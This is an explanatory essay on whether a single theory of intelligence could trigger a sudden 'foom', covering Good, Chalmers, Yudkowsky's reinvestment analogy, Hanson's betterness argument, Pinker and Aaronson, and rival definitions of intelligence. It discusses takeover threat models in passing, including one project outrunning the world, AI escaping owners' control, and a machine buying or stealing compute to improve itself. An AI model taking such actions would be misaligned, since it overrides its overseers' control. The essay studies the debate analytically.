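# Could one theory of intelligence set off a sudden intelligence explosion?

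## What an intelligence explosion is, and what exactly is disputed

An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines improve machine intelligence, each gain speeding up the next. The statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument for it in 1965. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have disagreed ever since about whether it is possible, how fast it would run, and whether it would happen across the whole economy or inside one machine. "Foom" is slang for the sudden, local version, in which one project's system goes within days, weeks or a few months from weak to stronger than the rest of the world combined. In some accounts of AI catastrophe, a single new insight into how intelligence works starts a foom. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such an insight exists, and readers easily mistake this for a much broader doubt.

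### Good's argument and the premise under it

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, until human intelligence was far behind. Good thought that building the first one would require a better understanding of the human brain, or human thought, or both, and much of the paper is about how brains might store memory and meaning. So the hope for a theory of mind was there from the start, but the explosion argument doesn't depend on one, because it begins once the first machine exists, however it was built.

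The key step in the argument is from a better machine to a better designer of machines. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates Good's paragraph as a chain that starts with a machine significantly more intelligent than its maker. If that machine can make another that is significantly more intelligent than any its own maker could have made, and the same holds for every later machine, the chain reaches superintelligence. Chalmers, a philosopher, defines superintelligence as a mind at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He calls the premise the proportionality thesis, which says that a gain of δ in the designer's intelligence yields a gain of δ in the intelligence of what it can design, and he considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

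Whether intelligence explodes depends heavily on this premise. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. If returns instead diminish in the way Chalmers imagines, a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence then keeps rising, but toward a limit about 21 percent above its starting point. Chalmers lists two other ways the premise could fail. There may be a ceiling on intelligence, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers.

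Chalmers's conclusion is also less dramatic than its reputation suggests. He allows decades for the step from human-level AI to something smarter, and decades more for the step to superintelligence, though he thinks "within years" would be a reasonable guess for the second step. His argument doesn't require one laboratory to build every system in the sequence. He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, in which the designers get faster but not smarter. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' own working time, and the designers run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the total approaches four years, though physical limits would stop the doublings long before the series was complete. Faster hardware of this sort could contribute to an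 intelligence explosion without anyone having learned anything new about intelligence.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Whether reinvested gains die out or build up is a quantitative question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the best-known defender of foom, introduced it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) with the example of a nuclear pile. Enrico Fermi's team built the pile, a heap of uranium and graphite bricks, at the University of Chicago, where it first sustained a chain reaction on December 2, 1942.

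The behavior of such a heap depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. If k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last and the reaction dies away, but if k is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, so the neutron count needed about 1,150 generations to double. In Chicago a doubling took two minutes, which was slow enough for the team to watch the readings climb for 28 minutes and then shut the pile down.

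The reaction was that slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come out late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Without those neutrons, the pile's k was 0.9946, too low to sustain a chain reaction. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Whether people can supervise a reaction with a given k therefore depends on how long a generation takes. In a bomb, k may be around 2.3.

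For AI, the counterpart of k is "returns on cognitive reinvestment", Yudkowsky's term for how much further a system improves by using its improved ability to improve itself. He sketches three cases.

If k is below 1, improvement fizzles out. Suppose improvement grows only with the logarithm of effort, as it might if most problems require exponentially more computing for each equal step forward. A system that puts in 1,000 units of work gains about 6.908 units. If it adds that gain to its effort and starts over, it gains about 6.915, and a third round raises the gain by less than a hundred-thousandth of a unit. In that case, people could build even millions of machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and little would change, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

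When k is slightly above 1, the result is combustion. The world economy has behaved this way for many decades, growing roughly exponentially as people reinvest what they gain. Thinking machines would serve as additional, eventually cheap, workers, and growth would speed up, perhaps to a doubling every month to every year. But no single machine would account for more than a small fraction of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson has not confirmed the description.

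The explosion needs a prompt k well above 1. On this point, Yudkowsky argues from human evolution, where getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. A machine could do the equivalent by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on other computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

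Yudkowsky insists that the pile is an illustration, and it doesn't give us a value of k for minds. Fermi could predict which pull of the control rod would make the reaction self-sustaining because he understood neutrons. Nobody has a comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a thinking program. Yudkowsky also calls his summary of the evolutionary evidence "incredibly oversimplified", and he analyses that evidence at more length later in his report.

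The value of k also leaves open whether one AI or many would go critical, which matters more for the dispute with Hanson. Yudkowsky allows that it might be a single AI or a worldwide population of them. If it is the whole population, everyone's tools improve together, and even a very high k need not put any single project ahead.

### Four claims that often travel together

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating the following as one prediction:

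- Machines will surpass people at more or less all mental work.
- Technological and economic progress will then run much faster than it does now.
- One project, small to begin with, will outrun the entire rest of the world within days, weeks or a few months.
- A single theoretical discovery about intelligence will make this happen.

In Hanson (2014), *I Still Don't Get Foom*, Hanson writes that he has always found it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at "pretty much all" mental tasks. He also accepts that progress will probably speed up, and that smarter machines may greatly raise growth rates. But he can't accept how uneven progress would have to be for a foom, in which a machine built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources starts out usually losing to one person with ordinary tools and takes over the world within weeks. In Hanson (2017), *Foom Justifies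 AI Risk Efforts Now*, he writes that believing in very smart machines, even soon, or in much faster growth is not enough to conclude that a foom will happen.

In *My Superintelligence Skepticism*, the economist Bryan Caplan is surprised that Hanson grants that superintelligence is even plausible. He points out that people with high IQs, including those who spend their careers studying intelligence, don't typically get smarter over time. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes a different claim, that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement, far enough to cause a break in human history. Someone could agree with Thorstad and think Hanson concedes too much, or reject Thorstad's case and still side with Hanson against foom.

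The claim about a discovery and the claim about one project can each be true without the other. A foom could start without any new theory. Hanson himself mentions that a system might cross some natural threshold, or reach an economy of scale, beyond which a larger system is disproportionately capable for its size. A great discovery could also come without a foom, if competitors learned of it quickly or if putting it to use took years of work. So an argument that no such discovery exists would rule out one possible cause of a foom but not the others.

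Hanson has attacked this route, a discovery-driven foom, most pointedly. In a passage from his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, reprinted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he describes a small team that finds an "as-yet-undiscovered but very powerful" set of innovations in the design of AI systems and keeps it secret long enough to win. The innovations would have to draw on something like a theory of intelligence, a compact set of principles for raising performance on most mental tasks at once. In *The Betterness Explosion*, Hanson (2011) argues that "intelligent" just means good at many mental tasks, so such a theory is about as likely as a theory of how to make everything better. He doesn't call such a theory impossible, but he wants clearer signs that it exists before anyone takes the fear especially seriously.

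Much practical advice depends on the answer. Firms, cities and nations are already more powerful than individuals, and Hanson thinks law, competition, social norms and politics keep them mostly in check. He expects the same institutions to cope with most AI systems that escape their owners' control. They would fail against a system that became stronger than everyone else combined before anyone could respond, and safety would then depend far more on the system's initial design. Hanson concludes that if foom is unlikely, working on AI risk now may be much less valuable. That inference is disputable because it assumes that ordinary institutions would still work against many capable machines at once.

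### How the dispute developed

Hanson and Yudkowsky once shared a blog, where they debated the question in late 2008. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves its own tools in private until it is ready to suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding. The two debated in person in 2011, and their exchanges were published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which ends with Yudkowsky's report on cognitive reinvestment. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the scenario to a much larger audience. Bostrom thought the climb from human level would more likely take minutes to years than decades, and that a single project might well end up in charge. Hanson complained that Bostrom analysed the consequences of a foom at length without arguing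 that anyone should expect one.

Interest in an intelligence explosion returned in 2025 and 2026, as AI systems began to take over parts of AI research, but the term has partly changed its meaning. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are concerned with AI that speeds up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a few years. This is a claim about the pace of progress, and it could be true with no single project in the lead. Others have revived the older picture, in which a small group discovers a far more efficient kind of AI than today's and the world is unprepared for it.

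### Some terms from machine learning

The 2008 debate predates the systems that now supply much of the evidence. Most of these are language models, programs that assign probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text and write by repeatedly choosing one. A model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers, often many billions of them, so that it gets better at predicting a huge body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is usually the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a loss of 1.39.

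Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in AI methods that lets developers get the same performance from less computation, or better performance from the same amount. It doesn't include gains from buying more or faster chips. A sudden intelligence explosion set off by a discovery would have to begin as algorithmic progress, in one very large step that helped with nearly every kind of mental task.

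## The comparison with a theory of betterness

Suppose someone discovers the basics of a grand unified theory of betterness. People everywhere work for years to make a few things slightly better, and in this story they achieve so little only because they lack the theory. The discoverer uses it to improve his own health, wealth, looks and work habits, and then the theory itself. After several rounds he can quickly improve almost anything. He might start a company and outdo everyone at winning over investors, customers and employees, run for office, or build a better weapon and conquer whoever opposes him. He can soon rule the world if he likes, so it seems very important that the first person to find the theory be nice.

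Hanson tells this story in *The Betterness Explosion* and expects it to sound silly. He writes that "better" is mostly a word about people and what they want, and asks why it should correspond to anything in the world that someone could make powerful discoveries about. He then tells much the same story about a discovery-driven foom, with a theory of intelligence in place of the theory of betterness. He puts "intelligence" in quotation marks because he thinks people who tell the foom story use the word to mean little more than betterness. He grants that they mean mental betterness, but adds that most of the betterness we care about is mental.

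### The argument in steps

Laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To call something intelligent is to say that it is broadly capable at mental tasks.
2. Broad capability consists of many distinct abilities, and there is no further ability called intelligence.
3. Apart from removing an artificial handicap, it is very hard to raise many different abilities at once.
4. Theories that are both very general and very useful are rare.
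5. So we should want clearer signs that a powerful theory of intelligence exists before we take the fear of one especially seriously.

The last line is easy to overstate. Hanson doesn't call the scenario impossible, and he accepts that growth could speed up enormously. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from someone more worried than he is, quotes a 2023 post in which he says the world economy may one day double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. The argument couldn't support a stronger conclusion anyway, because premises 3 and 4 are generalisations that allow exceptions. They can make a theory of intelligence improbable but can't rule it out. How improbable depends on how common the exceptions are, and the essay contains no estimate of that.

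### What the word covers

The first two premises are the least controversial. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a 2023 podcast conversation published by Hanania, Hanson says that Walmart counts as intelligent in this sense because its employees can do so many kinds of tasks, and that the United States counts as even smarter. He adds that people usually talk about the wealth of firms and countries rather than their intelligence. That is a small retreat from 2011, when he cited ordinary talk of intelligent companies and nations to support his definition.

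People on the other side of the foom debate accept much of this. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic published by MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, grants that any single figure for the overall intelligence of Google Maps or the chess computer Deep Blue would hide important skills and weaknesses. Recent work goes further. Togelius (2026), in *Complementary Intelligence*, calls talk of a single-dimensional intelligence "actively harmful" to understanding either people or machines, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that general intelligence is not a unified capacity. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* adds that human mental skills sometimes support one another, sometimes are largely unrelated and sometimes interfere with one another. If some do interfere, raising all of them together is harder than raising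 each one separately, which would strengthen premise 3.

But an explosion may not require every ability to rise. Chalmers suggested restating the argument in terms of any capacity that makes a system better at building systems with still more of that capacity. The capacity must also correlate with another that people care about. This version needs neither the word "intelligence" nor premise 1. Hanson could reply that designing AI systems also takes many abilities, from mathematics to managing a computer cluster, so we would still have to ask whether one theory could improve them all. That seems right, though designing AI systems takes fewer abilities than doing "pretty much anything".

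### Sedatives, bottlenecks and speed

Hanson notes an exception to premise 3. If a person is drugged so heavily that they can hardly think, removing the drug will suddenly improve many of their mental abilities. He treats this as a special case because somebody imposed the handicap.

The drug in this exception can impair everything at once only because many mental abilities depend on an alert brain. That shared dependency doesn't guarantee that anyone can improve all those abilities together. Lack of oxygen harms every kind of thinking, for example, but extra oxygen won't make a healthy person a genius. Still, nobody can tell from a list of a system's abilities whether an unnoticed bottleneck is limiting it. Bottlenecks can also be natural. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2022 that the width of the birth canal, the need to move around and a tight energy budget all restricted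 the size of the human brain, and that evolution didn't design it for algebraic number theory. If a machine escapes limits like these, the effect might resemble the drug wearing off.

Speed is another way to raise many abilities at once. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) debates with the psychologist Steven Pinker whether "superintelligence" means anything. He has no definition, so he gives the example of an AI that would say whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson thinks a population of such minds, with sped-up versions of other scientists and artists, would leave the original humans with little intellectual work to do.

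Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas, and that a faster Einstein would only have recommended world government sooner. He also argued that a constant speedup helps little in searching a space that grows exponentially. If the number of possible theories doubles with every added unit of complexity, a thousandfold speedup extends the search by only about ten units, because two to the tenth power is 1,024. Particle accelerator experiments and clinical trials would also take as long as before.

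The point about exponential search fails against this example. As Aaronson answered, a simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories, and the speedup comes on top of that. Pinker's point about experiments is much harder to dismiss. Hanson made a related point to Hanania, that doubling the number of researchers or the speed at which they run wouldn't necessarily double economic growth.

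Premise 3 is too strong as worded, because faster hardware would raise every ability that is limited by thinking time. This exception gives little support to a discovery-driven foom, since building a faster chip isn't the same as learning how intelligence works.

### How rare is rare?

Premise 4 draws on a picture of knowledge that Hanson took from Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher known for early programs that searched for new concepts and rules. In this picture, knowledge forms a hierarchy, with very abstract ideas at the top and local facts at the bottom. Someone who runs a coal plant uses a little thermodynamics and a lot of knowledge about where the pipes go and who works on Tuesdays. Hanson told Hanania that most useful knowledge is fairly far down, whereas a general truth about intelligence would be near the top, alongside basic decision theory and basic facts about algorithms.

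Hanson acknowledges that general discoveries have more impact. If ninety-nine discoveries help with one task each and another helps with fifty, the typical discovery is narrow, but the broad one accounts for 50 of the 149 improvements, or about a third. Hanson thinks that even weighted by impact, the average discovery isn't very high in the hierarchy. This is a claim about history, so it needs historical evidence.

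In his 2023 restatement, *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson lists broad technologies as one of three things that are rare. The other two are very lumpy advances, where progress comes in a few large steps, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. A reader objected that broad technologies and lumpy advances probably go together, since an ability to improve oneself would also make progress fast. If a foom needs all three, that would make it more likely. Suppose each has a one in ten chance. If they are independent, the chance of getting all three is one in a thousand. If half of all broad technologies also arrive in one large lump, the chance is one in two hundred, which is five times larger but still small.

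### Better tea and better cars

Readers attacked the comparison itself in the comments under the 2011 post. One argued that no single mechanism could underlie a better cup of tea, a better car and a better planet, so a "general theory of betterness" is only a string of words and nothing about intelligence follows from it. The commenter thought there could well be a mechanism that supports all kinds of intelligent behavior, and that someone might find out how to improve it. Hanson answered that a comprehensive theory of intelligence pretty much is a comprehensive theory of betterness, and that such theories can exist but "are unlikely to add great power". The commenter complained that Hanson had used the empty concept again, and gave up.

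The commenter was defending what can be called the common-mechanism view, that most mental abilities depend on one mechanism that can be improved, such as a general method of learning. Hanson holds the bundle view, that intelligence is a collection of separate abilities with no single thing behind them to improve. The commenter seems right that the comparison with betterness can't decide between these views. Tea and cars may have nothing in common except that people want them to be good, but mental tasks all involve taking in information and working out what to do with it. So a shared mechanism might be possible precisely because the abilities are mental, a qualification that Hanson put in parentheses.

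The idea of a betterness theory has some content, though. Anyone who tries variations, measures which ones people prefer and keeps the winners has a method that improves both tea and cars. The method is general and useful, but it has never let one person take over the world. Perhaps Hanson meant something like this when he said that such theories can exist without adding great power. If so, the disagreement is about how much a general theory of mental tasks would add, and neither side in the thread had evidence about that.

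Others in the thread doubted that a theory was necessary. One commenter imagined a working mind in software, whose owners add a batch of neurons to see if it runs mazes better, or rewire a copy of its hearing to take in other kinds of data. A theory would speed this up, but trial and error might be enough. If so, Hanson's argument does not rule out a foom by trial and error. Another reader thought that Hanson had picked the wrong obstacle, and that things are hard to improve because they are already good or already complicated. The reader's example was the computer game StarCraft II, which would be hard to make even 20 percent more efficient. This difficulty is a reason to expect diminishing returns, even for a mind with only one ability.

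### Superpowers and the nineteenth-century sceptic

Pinker reached a conclusion close to Hanson's with a different argument. He suggested that intelligence is something like the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is clever under professional rules can be stupid under college rules, and any strategy for winning is stupid if you're trying to lose. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that there will therefore be no wonder algorithm and no foom, "just better and better gadgets".

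That doesn't follow, because two goals that call for different behavior may still require the same skill. A good coach, for example, can read either rulebook and plan accordingly. Pinker's evidence from 2022 is also out of date. He observed that nobody was using GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, to answer their email or write a legal brief. People now use its successors for both, and the same model does both jobs.

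Pinker made his best-known comparison a month later, in a follow-up that Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, where he likens superintelligence to "superpower". He argues that being able to define superpower as flight, super-strength, X-ray vision and so on, and to recognise Superman, doesn't show that an advanced physiology called superpower produces all of these abilities. People have built machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays, but each uses its own technology, and the word "superpower" doesn't help anyone understand them.

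Aaronson first answered Pinker's charge that superintelligence is incoherent. He said that a perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea that physics forbids, and that he knew of no law of physics or logic forbidding superintelligence. When Pinker insisted that the idea corresponds to no actual phenomenon and is only a projection of human imagination, Aaronson gave the computer as a counterexample. People use it to talk to friends, play music, read books, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult sums. A nineteenth-century sceptic told about such a future device could reasonably have asked why anyone would bundle such different abilities together, as if one superpower would provide them all.

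Pinker had also written to Aaronson that people overestimate future technology as well as underestimate it. They predicted nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, for example, which never came. He added that even a single human ability can be very hard to automate, and gave driving as an example, which he still thought was years or decades away from automation. Aaronson replied by returning to the sceptic. He conceded that the sceptic would have been entirely right to warn the designers of computers that each of those jobs would take enormous work, since the whole project would take about a century. But he argued that the sceptic would have been wrong to treat this difficulty as proof that the imagined device made no sense.

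This exchange shows the weakness in both Pinker's comparison and Hanson's. Knowing that a word names a sum doesn't tell us whether the parts of the sum share a cause. A country's annual rainfall is a sum over thousands of places, and one wet season can increase rainfall in most of them. Its number of accidents is also a sum, but drownings, falls and house fires have little in common, and no single precaution would prevent them all. Premises 1 and 2 are about the word, so they can't support premise 3, which is about causes.

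Hanson's 2023 version is better on this point. He told Hanania that some abstractions correspond to something in the world with a knob we can turn, while others only sum up our hopes. Nobody looks for a knob that makes the world nicer, for example. He leaves open which kind intelligence is, at least for individual people, because people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and something must cause that. He asks how a system would turn its own knob. A firm can't become richer just by wanting to, and a person who sets out to become smarter can practise and study but soon runs out of things to try.

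This puts pressure on believers in foom to describe a mechanism. *The Futility of Intelligence* makes the same demand more bluntly, arguing that calling a machine's advantage "intelligence" doesn't let you predict anything about it that you couldn't predict before. But being unable to describe a mechanism isn't evidence that none exists, since people in the nineteenth century who thought computers were possible couldn't have described a microprocessor.

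### Health, fitness and computing

Another way to test the argument is to run it on other words that cover many things, where we now know what happened.

Being healthy means having many organs that all work well, and in 1850 cholera, tuberculosis, infected wounds and fever after childbirth must have looked like separate problems. The germ theory of disease went on to help with all of them, though a doctor who followed Hanson's reasoning would have asked for clearer signs before expecting one theory to do that. Hanania raised this case and said he thought he would rather have germ theory than a surgeon's detailed knowledge of technique. Hanson replied that abstract ideas usually need many concrete ones before they're of any use. To build a steam engine, you need to know which metals melt at what temperature, and you can't get that from thermodynamics. In fact people built the engine first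 and worked out thermodynamics to explain it.

Both have a point. One idea did improve many parts of health, so a doctor who accepted the argument would have wrongly concluded that no such idea existed. But the idea did little for broken bones or failing hearts, and its benefits took decades of work on sewers, sterile surgery and vaccines. It also worked by removing something harmful, so it looks much like the sedative case, except that nobody had imposed the handicap.

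The argument is stronger when it compares intelligence to athletic fitness. Pinker observes that in the pentathlon better swimmers also tend to be better fencers and shooters, and some of that presumably comes from shared causes such as a strong heart. A coach can work on those causes, and anabolic steroids raise strength and speed together. But the gains run out early, however high the dose. A build that suits the marathon is also a disadvantage in the shot put, and athletes still have to practice fencing to learn it. So a bundle of abilities can share causes, and people can know how to improve those causes, without anything like an explosion.

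The argument is weakest when applied to computing. An engineer in 1850 would have expected to need one machine for arithmetic, another for playing tunes and a third for sending messages. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of that machine. Sums, tunes and letters can all be written as strings of symbols, and a few basic operations on symbols, carried out in the right order, are enough for any task that a step-by-step procedure can do. The order of the operations is the program, and changing the program changes what the machine does. A faster processor therefore speeds up almost every program. One compact, very general theory covered many apparently unrelated abilities, and few people in 1850 could have pointed to signs of it.

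Turing's discovery didn't give the first computers many skills, though. A universal machine can run a good chess program, but someone has to find the program, and for decades people wrote programs mostly one task at a time. Similarly, in Hanson's example, people could foresee the cell phone long before anyone could sell it, because they still needed cheaper chips and enough towers. So a general theory can exist, and can matter enormously, without one project getting far ahead of everyone else within weeks. Turing's case is strong evidence against premise 4 as a reason to dismiss the theory, but it hardly weakens Hanson's doubts about foom.

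### Hanson since 2011

Hanson has kept the argument but changed how he puts it. By 2014 he was defining intelligence as an ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks, which is a more careful wording of premise 1. In the passage from his 2016 book that Muehlhauser reprints, he replaces the grand theory with a big innovation in the software architecture of an AI system. This is a fairer version of the view he opposes, because an innovation in architecture doesn't have to explain what intelligence is. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from 2019, he doubted that AI progress would be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning, and he put human-level AI at least a century away. That date now looks much too late, but the betterness argument never depended on it. In 2023 he put the probability that a fast AI takeoff ends the world below 1 percent, based on several arguments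 besides this one. As of 2026 he doesn't appear to have changed his mind about the theory.

Aaronson has moved a long way in the other direction. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a post from September in which he writes that the Singularity has already started and is "just wildly unevenly distributed". He expects that no one will ever again need him to prove a theorem, but he still unloads his own dishwasher. Such uneven progress fits the bundle view better than it fits one discovery that raises everything together. It's weak evidence, though, because a machine that proves theorems would also need hands to unload a dishwasher.

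## What "intelligence" is taken to mean

Hanson treats intelligence as a total, which an inventor can improve only by improving the things that go into it. Many believers in foom wouldn't choose this definition. They usually mean an ability to learn, or an ability to get results in almost any field. The difference matters because an inventor might be able to improve a process of learning directly.

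### Three definitions

In 2014, Hanson defined intelligence as average ability over many mental tasks. He combined this definition with the view that brains and computers do mental tasks by combining modules, parts that each do one kind of mental work. On this view, a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To become much better across that range, it would need much better versions of about that many modules, so improving any single one would not be enough. This is a claim about how brains and software work, and it could be false even if everyone adopted his definition.

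Yudkowsky prefers to define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. Deep Blue, for example, steered chess games toward positions in which it had won, while the world champion Garry Kasparov tried to steer them elsewhere. The better the outcome has to be, the fewer possible futures qualify, so a stronger optimizer can hit a smaller target. If one in a thousand random circuit layouts is as fast as one engineer's design, and one in a million is as fast as a rival's, the rival has hit a target a thousand times smaller.

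"Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes the engineer from natural selection, which also solves problems of every kind but takes far longer and is far more wasteful. The definition concerns results and leaves open whether a mind gets them from many separate skills or from one.

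The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by learning rather than results, and treats skill as only the product of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the designers built in (priors), how much practice the system had (experience), and how far the new tasks differ from what it practised (generalization difficulty). Without those corrections, developers could get high scores on any number of tasks by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the system might still fail at anything new.

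The idea that intelligence is efficient learning is much older than AI. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) traces it to H. Woodrow's phrase "the capacity to acquire capacity", and notes that people tend to call a child gifted for learning fast rather than for knowing many facts. But this definition probably doesn't cover everything people mean by "intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

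Testing it is also difficult. Chollet's tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, consist of unfamiliar puzzles that most people find easy but that a system can't solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Definitions based on performance can instead be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially.

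### Four tasks and three systems

Suppose system A scores 90, 90, 20 and 20 on four tasks, and system B scores 60 on each. System C starts at 10 on every task, but ten hours of practice on any one raises its score on that task to 90, and it doesn't forget what it has learned.

| System | Scores on the four tasks | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 90, 20, 20 | 55 | 76 |
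| B | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C, before practice | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C, after 30 hours | 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 82 |

With equal weights, B is more intelligent than A. If the first two tasks matter four times as much as the others, A is well ahead. The systems are the same in both cases, so an average depends on the choice of tasks and weights. Hanson at one point counts mental tasks by their economic value, which would supply weights, but those weights would change whenever machines made a task cheap. Legg and Hutter's measure, an average over all computable environments, uses a formula to set the weights.

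The choice of weights is less of a problem for superintelligence. If one system beats another at every task, it has a higher average whatever the weights, so a machine that was better than people at practically everything would be more intelligent on almost any average. The weights matter earlier, when a system is far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others, and people argue about whether it has reached human level.

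By Hanson's definition, C starts as the least intelligent of the three, because the average reflects its talent for learning only after C has used it. With equal weights, C's average is 50 after twenty hours, still behind the other two, and it passes them with the third task.

By Chollet's definition, we can't rank A and B from their scores alone, because we'd also have to know how much practice and built-in knowledge each one needed to reach them. If A needed 1,000 hours of practice to go from 10 to 90 on each of its good tasks, it gained 0.08 points an hour. C gains 8 points an hour, so it is a hundred times as efficient if both began with the same built-in knowledge. But if C's designers had stored worked solutions to all four tasks in its memory, its gains over ten hours of practice would be much weaker evidence of intelligence.

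Under Yudkowsky's definition, the best choice depends largely on the deadline. Someone who needs a result within the hour should choose A or B, while someone who can wait a week should choose C. Learning counts here as one means of getting results, along with what the system can already do.

Definitions of intelligence give different results for a system that has stopped learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines acquisition efficiency as the useful structure a system gains divided by the energy it dissipates while learning. Once learning stops, the gain is zero and so is the efficiency, though the system is as capable as before. The paper therefore treats acquisition efficiency as a flow and measures what the system already has separately, as a stock. An intelligence explosion could even run on systems that never learn while in use, as long as each is good enough at designing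 its successor, so Chollet's measure can't be the only one that matters.

### One ability to acquire the others

Still, the difference between having many abilities and having one ability to acquire others matters more to Hanson's argument than the choice of weights. To raise A's score on the third task, its developers have to work on that task. If C's developers find a way to halve the practice it needs, C gets better at learning all four tasks, and probably others that aren't on the list. A system that learns everything in the same way has a single place to improve, which is missing when intelligence is defined as an average of abilities.

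That last condition is easy to miss, because C might get exactly the same scores from four separate learning methods, one for each task, that happen to be equally fast. Its developers would then have four things to improve instead of one. We can measure speed of learning from outside, but we can't tell from that measurement how many mechanisms produce it.

Hanson expects learning, like intelligence, to be a bundle of many abilities. He wrote in 2014 that to be much better at learning, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which he considers very hard for a small project. His answer is consistent, but the definition of intelligence as an average doesn't support it, so it needs separate evidence.

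Chollet's definition also depends on the choice of tasks, because it measures efficiency "over a scope of tasks". Suppose system D gains 16 points an hour on two of the four tasks and only 1 point an hour on the others. Its average is 8.5, slightly better than C's 8, but most people would probably call C the more general learner. Chollet's definition does add a plausible place to look for a common mechanism.

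### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks the phrase means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialized and only feels general. His example was chess, which he says people are terrible at because they don't have the memory to search through enough possible moves.

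Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it learns. But he argued that a general system's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines. As for chess, he was more impressed that people invented it, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

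Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They deny confusing the two ideas, since they think people are neither general nor universal. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they say is far from obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. They even say that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards.

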